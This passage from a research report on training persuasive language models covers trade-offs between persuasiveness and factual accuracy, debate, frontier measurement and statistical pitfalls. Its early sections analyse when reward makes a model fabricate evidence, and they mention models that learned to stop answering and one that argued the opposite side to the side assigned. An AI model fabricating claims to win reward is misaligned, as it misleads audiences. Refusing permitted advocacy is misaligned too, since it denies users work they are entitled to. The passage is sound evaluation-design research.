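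The gap could arise because good evidence for one side is scarcer, because the model learned less of that evidence, or because the checker judges that side's claims more harshly. The first would be a limit of the position, while the others would be faults of the model or the checker. A developer could distinguish the first two by giving the model documents prepared by each campaign and seeing whether the gap closes. The distinction matters politically because, if the model knows less about one side, a uniform penalty for false claims would make it a weaker advocate for that side than the evidence justifies.

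### Consequences for training

The same penalty for false claims affects each position differently. The table gives hypothetical belief shifts for a truthful message and for one that relies on a fabricated claim.

| Position | Truthful message | Fabricated evidence | Charge needed to favour the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 0.35 | 0.40 | Above 0.05 |
| Weakly supported | 0.20 | 0.40 | Above 0.20 |
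| False | 0.05 | 0.40 | Above 0.35 |

A developer who sets the penalty at 0.10 after testing only well-supported positions would see an honest model, but it would fabricate when arguing for the other two types. The mix of positions in training therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. Datasets that ask a model to argue both sides of each question will often assign it the weaker side, where fabrication increases the reward most. Leaving false positions out of training would avoid reinforcing fabrication on them, but the model would get no practice handling them.

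A floor on average accuracy lets accurate messages offset inaccurate ones, both within a position and across positions. A model that is fully accurate on the well-supported half of positions can drop to a precision of 0.40 on the rest and still average 0.70. The floor should therefore apply to each position separately. For positions with little evidence, it makes more sense to keep the same floor and accept less persuasion, although the floor is harder to meet there, because lowering it would permit more false claims where the incentive to make them is strongest.

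The model also needs an acceptable alternative to fabricating. Suppose it earns 0.10 for openly declining to argue. If the penalty for fabricating is above 0.30, it would decline the false position in the table and argue truthfully for the other two. If declining earned 0.25, it would decline the weakly supported position too. That could stop the model from arguing for defensible minority views that have been little researched, just as KnowRL's reward for refusals led most of its models to stop answering.

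Declining openly is better than arguing for the opposite side, as GPT-5.2 usually did. GPT-5.2's response protected the participants from false beliefs, but a charity or campaign that asked for advocacy would want to know that it wasn't getting any. The model could also concede part of the case and defend the strongest version that the evidence supports. The reward would need to give some credit for this, since a concession probably makes the argument less persuasive.

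Studying this limit requires a way to judge how well the evidence supports a position. Costello and colleagues fact-checked the conspiracy theories, which works for claims such as that the Moon landing was staged, but not for whether private schools should pay VAT. Many true facts support each side of the VAT question, so the two sides' frontiers between persuasion and accuracy may not differ much.

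A second advocate could help when the position can't be fact-checked, because pointing out what the first model omits helps the opponent's case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of true and false statements about science and technology. When a single model argued for one of the statements, the share of human judges who chose the true one barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. After a debate between two models, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

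Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to its side's general line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards a shared position. That drift would be a problem in a debate, but it is close to the concession a developer would want from an honest persuader. Results were also mixed with weaker language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall was not quite significant. The audience in persuasion training is usually a language model, so adding an opponent might not make that audience harder to mislead.

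## Measuring the frontier between persuasion and accuracy

To find out how much persuasiveness a model must give up to reach a given level of accuracy, a developer has to train a set of models, measure persuasion and accuracy for each, and keep the combinations that no other model beats. Mistakes along the way can make a trade-off appear where none exists or hide a real one.

### The procedure

The developer first fixes the positions and the audience, so that every model argues the same cases to the same kind of people. Hackenburg and colleagues started with 611 topics from the website of the polling company YouGov, which GPT-4o cut to 384. GPT-4o then wrote 360 more positions, half leaning left and half leaning right. The researchers removed unclear or irrelevant positions by hand, which left 697. They labelled these by party lean (49% Labour, 31% Conservative, the rest neutral) but not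 by how much evidence supports each one. Measuring the frontier requires evidence labels too, because a shortage of true facts limits how persuasive an accurate model can be.

The evaluation should use positions held out of training, and enough of them to measure small differences. The nutrition task that Wei and colleagues used to test their models outside the courtroom had only 28 games, which is too few.

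Next, the developer trains models from the same starting point at several accuracy weights or floors. Each setting needs at least three runs with different random seeds, because the spread among them shows how much of the difference between settings could be chance.

The third step is to measure persuasion, ideally on people and against a control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point between two models, a developer would need about 3,700 people per model. Testing eight models would take about 29,000 people, roughly as many as took part in the largest of the three British studies. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 900 people per model. These estimates assume that final opinions vary by about 15 points (one standard deviation) after adjusting for starting opinions, as the standard errors in the British experiments imply.

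People who leave early also affect the result. In the second British study, 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5 left before giving a final opinion, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the model annoyed the people who left, the average among those who stayed overstates how persuasive it was. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, GPT-4.5's estimated effect fell from 11.42 points to 10.95.

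The fourth step is to measure accuracy with a checker that wasn't used in training. Two models that appeared in both the second and third British studies show why all the models should go through that checker in the same study.

| Model | Persuasion, study 2 | Persuasion, study 3 | Accurate claims, study 2 | Accurate claims, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 | 8.6 | 79.7% | 88.8% |
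| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 69.7% | 81.0% |

The second and third studies used the same 697 positions and eight prompts. Persuasion changed little between them, but accuracy rose by 9 and 11 points. The cause is unclear, and the increase is about twice as large as the accuracy gain from supervised fine-tuning. A developer who compared one model's accuracy in the second study with another's in the third could easily mistake this increase for an effect of training.

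Finally, the developer plots every run, including the failures, and marks the non-dominated ones. Each point needs an interval on both axes. The developer can get these by drawing a new random sample of positions from the original list, with repeats allowed, recalculating everything, and repeating this a thousand times. Each sample should include whole positions rather than individual conversations, because conversations about the same position tend to have similar results. The developer can then report how often each model stays non-dominated.

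The intervals matter most when a change seems to raise persuasiveness without lowering accuracy. In the third study, reward-model selection raised the persuasiveness of commercial models by 0.80 points, while their accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.30 points (interval −1.08 to +0.47). In the Llama models, the same method had lowered accuracy by about one point for each point of persuasion gained. That ratio would predict a fall of 0.77 here, which is inside the interval, so the study can't show whether the commercial models avoided the trade-off seen in Llama.

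### Frontiers that come from noise

Suppose a developer trains ten models that are in fact equally persuasive and equally accurate, and measures each with some error. About three of them will look non-dominated. To see why, rank them from most to least persuasive. The first is always non-dominated. The second is non-dominated only if it measured as more accurate than the first, which happens half the time. The third has to beat both, which happens a third of the time, and so on:

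$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 2.9$$

The line through these three models will also slope downwards, because if one model on the frontier is more persuasive than another, it must be less accurate. Every plotted frontier with more than one point slopes downwards for this reason, even if persuasion and accuracy are unrelated. The slope is evidence of a trade-off only if it is larger than the errors alone could produce.

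The best result in a set also looks better than it is. If the persuasion measurements have a standard error of 0.7 points, the best of 20 identical models will appear about 1.3 points more persuasive than its true value. Choosing the non-dominated models with one group of people and reporting their scores from a second group corrects this.

A developer who can't afford a second group can shrink the estimates toward the average. Suppose the measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.0 across models and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.7. Error then accounts for about half of the variance (0.49 of 1.0), so a model that measured 2 points above the average is probably about 1 point above it.

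### Short training runs, mixed positions and gaps

Training with a strong accuracy penalty can take longer to raise persuasion. If the developer stops all runs at the same early step, the slower run's lower persuasion can look like a trade-off for accuracy. The numbers below are invented.

| Training steps | Low accuracy weight | High accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points, 78% accurate | 7 points, 90% accurate |
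| 400 | 10 points, 76% accurate | 10 points, 91% accurate |

After 100 steps neither model dominates the other. After 400 the high-weight model is just as persuasive and much more accurate, so the apparent trade-off only reflected how fast the models learned. A short run can also understate a trade-off, as it would have in the Old Bailey experiments, where fabrications kept increasing during training. Plotting several saved versions of each run until both measures level off guards against both errors. Reporting only the best saved version would again risk picking a lucky result.

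Averaging over positions can also hide a trade-off. For example, if raising the accuracy weight makes the model more persuasive on well-supported positions and less persuasive on weakly supported ones, the average may barely change.

| Accuracy weight | Well-supported positions | Weakly supported positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 points, 80% | 9 points, 50% | 9 points, 65% |
| Medium | 10 points, 88% | 8 points, 70% | 9 points, 79% |
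| High | 11 points, 96% | 7 points, 90% | 9 points, 93% |

A campaign with a weak case would lose 2 points by choosing the accurate model, and one with a strong case would gain 2, although the average column suggests that accuracy doesn't reduce persuasion. The truth instruction that Costello and colleagues tested produced a smaller difference of this kind between debunking and promoting conspiracy theories. A developer should plot a separate frontier for each level of evidence and combine them only for a stated mix of positions.

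A frontier with few points also leaves a lot unknown between them. In the introduction's invented example, model B scores 9 points and 90%, and model D scores 11 points and 78%. Serving each half the time gives 10 points and 84% on average, so the frontier between them is at least that good. An undiscovered model could reach almost 11 points and almost 90%, nearly dominating both. A smooth curve drawn through B and D would hide this uncertainty. The developer can train at weights between the two settings and, if the results jump from one model to the other, train with an accuracy floor of 84% instead.

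### Working through a two-by-two experiment

An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how to test whether a model is on the frontier. They studied two methods, selecting replies with a reward model and supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations. They tested two sizes of Llama with neither method, each method alone, and both together, using 19,337 participants. The table gives the persuasion effect in points relative to the control group.

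| Condition | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Selection only | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Averaged over the two sizes, selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered accuracy by 2.22. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points and persuasion by a non-significant 0.26. Adding the two methods' effects gives gains of about 2.6 points in persuasion and 2.7 in accuracy for models with both. The researchers measured the persuasiveness of this combination directly but didn't report its accuracy separately, so the accuracy figure is only a sum.

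The addition seems to assume that the two methods don't interfere with each other. In a balanced experiment, it doesn't need to. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the average results with neither method, selection only, fine-tuning only, and both. The overall effect of selection is the average of its effect without fine-tuning ($b-a$) and its effect with it ($d-c$). The overall effect of fine-tuning works the same way, so the sum is

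$$\frac{(b-a)+(d-c)}{2} + \frac{(c-a)+(d-b)}{2} = d-a$$

This is the difference between using both methods and using neither, whether or not the methods interact. For persuasion, a separate analysis that allowed for an interaction estimated +2.45 for selection alone, +0.39 for fine-tuning alone and −0.26 for the interaction, which add up to the same 2.58.

The formula requires four groups of equal size, and the accuracy groups were probably less equal. The accuracy analysis covers about 14,600 conversations and the claim counts about 19,400, apparently because a conversation without claims has no accuracy score. If the group with both methods had about a fifth more scored conversations than the group with neither, the sum would be wrong by about a twentieth of the interaction. Even a 10-point interaction would then change the sum by only half a point.

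The interval for the accuracy gain, calculated from the two published standard errors, is about 1.4 to 4.0 points. The gain is 1.9 points if we use average ratings on the 0–100 scale instead of the share of claims rated above 50. The combination therefore beat the untuned models on both measures, and the untuned models were not on the frontier. The combination also made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, so it didn't gain accuracy by saying less.

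Neither fine-tuned condition dominates the other. If the two methods don't interfere on accuracy, adding selection to a fine-tuned model raises persuasion by about 2.2 points and lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

The models without fine-tuning received one of the eight strategy prompts, but the fine-tuned models received none, so part of the 4.89-point gain may come from leaving the prompts out. This matters to a developer who wants to copy the method, but it doesn't affect the conclusion about the frontier, because the combined condition was achievable and did better.

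The untuned result is also an average over eight prompts. In that study, the information prompt was about 1.6 points more persuasive than the average prompt, so selection with that prompt might have been more persuasive than the combined condition, though probably less accurate. A plot of the full frontier would show each prompt separately.

### Why two measures are not enough

The models below are invented. All four have a persuasion effect of 9 points and a factual precision of 95%. The last column shows how many more questions readers answer correctly on a ten-question factual quiz after the conversation, compared with a control group.

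| Model's approach | Checkable claims per conversation | Claims with a figure, date or named source | Change in quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced evidence | 14 | 60% | +1.5 |
| Vague claims | 14 | 15% | +0.3 |
| Stories | 3 | 60% | +0.1 |
| Selective facts | 14 | 60% | −0.8 |

All four models would fall at the same point on a plot of persuasion against precision. Information density distinguishes the storyteller from the others, specificity distinguishes the vague model, and only the quiz distinguishes the model that misleads people with true statements.

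Counting figures, dates and named sources is a crude measure of specificity, because a model can add a date to a vague sentence. A better measure would be how many plausible states of the world each claim rules out. If a fraction $q$ of the plausible values would make a claim true, its specificity is $-\log_2 q$ bits. Suppose the revenue from ending the VAT break has 16 plausible values, all equally likely. "More than half a billion pounds" might be true for 8 of them and score 1 bit, while "between 1.4 and 1.6 billion" might be true for one and score 4 bits. The developer has to choose the list of plausible values, and should do so before seeing the model's claims.

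The quiz questions also need to be written before training starts, and they should cover facts the model has a reason to leave out. In the private schools case, these might include pupil numbers, the revenue estimate and the cost of state places for pupils who move. Participants' ratings of how much they learned can't replace the quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with "I feel like I learned a lot". Selecting replies for persuasiveness raised that rating by 3.28 points out of 100 in the Llama models, while the share of accurate claims fell.

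Adding all these measures as axes would make the comparison less useful, because each extra axis makes it harder for one model to dominate another. If ten models were identical, random error would make about three of them look non-dominated with two axes, about five with three independent axes, and about eight with five. A better approach is to keep persuasion and precision as the axes and set minimum levels for the other measures, such as at least ten checkable claims and no fall in the quiz score. Models that miss a minimum would stay on the plot with a different symbol.

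### Summarising a frontier in one number

Researchers often want a single score for a whole frontier, and a common choice is hypervolume. With two measures, it is the area of the region that the frontier's points dominate, down to a reference point that marks the worst acceptable result. Take the introduction's three non-dominated models: A (6 points, 95%), B (9 points, 90%) and D (11 points, 78%). With a reference point of zero persuasion and 50% precision, the area is

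$$6 \times 45 + 3 \times 40 + 2 \times 28 = 446$$

The first term covers persuasion from 0 to 6 points, where model A is the most accurate choice. The second covers 6 to 9 points, where B is the most accurate, and the third covers 9 to 11 points, which only D reaches.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. Suppose a rival laboratory has a single model with an effect of 10 points and a precision of 98%. With a reference of 50% precision, its hypervolume is 480, which is higher than that of the three models. The order reverses if the reference is 0% precision, because the rival then scores 980 and the three models score 996. Someone who would never use a model below 50% precision should prefer the 50% reference, but a paper might use 0% without explaining why.

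Hypervolume also doesn't show which part of the frontier improved. With the reference at 50%, adding a model with an effect of 14 points and a precision of 60% raises the score by 30, even though it gives campaigners a tool that gets 40% of its claims wrong. Eliminating the remaining errors of model A, the most accurate model, by raising its precision from 95% to 100% also raises the score by 30.

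Adding runs never lowers the score and can raise it even if the new runs are just luckier measurements of the same model. Comparisons therefore need equal numbers of runs and a second measurement of the winners. Wei and colleagues' frontier would need its own reference point because its second axis counts misaligned strategies.

### Whether simulated receivers can stand in for people

Simulated receivers would make a frontier much cheaper to measure. The best direct evidence that they can match people is El and Zou's sales test, in which human and simulated buyers preferred the trained model's pitches almost equally often. The human buyers preferred them in 56.2% of 925 choices, with an interval of about 53% to 59%.

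El and Zou didn't repeat the comparison with people for their other model or their other two tasks. A receiver used to plot a frontier has to rank many models as people would, and one pair of models isn't enough to test that.

A simulated receiver's most damaging error would be one that varies with the accuracy of the model being tested. If the receiver is more easily convinced by false claims than people are, it will exaggerate the persuasiveness of the least accurate models and make the trade-off look steeper than it is. A developer could test for this by measuring the persuasiveness of about eight models of varying accuracy with both people and the receiver. If the receiver's error grows as accuracy falls, the frontier measured with it has the wrong shape.

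Another approach is to fit the receiver to human conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model. They trained it to predict opinion change and, to reduce overfitting, also the person's next reply, whether the person gave a message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. In tests with people, using the reward model's choices made Llama more persuasive, but not the commercial models in the second study. A fitted receiver can therefore capture something real about people and still be of little use for comparing similar models.

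Simulated and human measurements can also be combined. The developer runs each participant's conversation with a simulated copy that has the same starting opinion and background, then simulates many more people. The estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \bar{h} + k\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{matched}})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average opinion change among people, $\bar{s}_{\text{matched}}$ is the average among their simulated copies, and $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ is the average over the larger simulated group. The factor $k$ sets how far the estimate relies on the simulation. The human average anchors the result, so a receiver that is too easily persuaded doesn't distort it.

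How many people this saves depends on the correlation $r$ between each person's change and their copy's change. With the best $k$ and a very large simulated group, the developer needs $1-r^2$ times the original number of people.

| Correlation between person and copy | People needed per model to detect a 1-point difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,700 |
| 0.3 | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 2,800 |
| 0.8 | 1,300 |

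The saving is small unless the simulation predicts individuals well, and matching an average, as in the sales experiment, doesn't show that it does. Simulated receivers are more useful for discarding poor settings cheaply, so that researchers can focus human tests on the few models that might be on the frontier.

### A checklist for claims that a model is persuasive and accurate

The table lists questions to ask about any such claim. The right-hand column answers them for the Llama models that combined fine-tuning with reply selection, where the evidence is some of the best available.

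| Question | Answer for the combined Llama models |
|---|---|
| Whose opinions changed, and compared with whom? | About 4,800 UK adults, compared with people who discussed a non-political topic |
| How accurate is the model, as well as how much did it improve? | Roughly 74% to 80% of claims were accurate, adding the gain to the untuned models' scores, so at least a fifth were not |
| Did the checker play any part in training? | No, although the checker and the reward model were both versions of GPT-4o |
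| How did the researchers treat conversations without checkable claims? | They left them out of the accuracy average, which apparently removed about a quarter of conversations across the four conditions |
| Did the model make fewer or vaguer claims? | It made more claims, but nobody measured how specific they were |
| Did the comparison model have the same prompts? | No, the untuned models had strategy prompts and the fine-tuned ones didn't |
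| Did the researchers pick this model after seeing many results? | No, it was one of four conditions they had planned |
| Does the result hold for weakly supported positions? | Unknown, because the results average over 697 positions |
| Does it hold for other audiences and after people have time to check? | Unknown, because participants were paid volunteers in the UK who answered straight after the conversation |
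| Did people end up with truer beliefs? | Unknown, because the study measured opinions and had no factual quiz |
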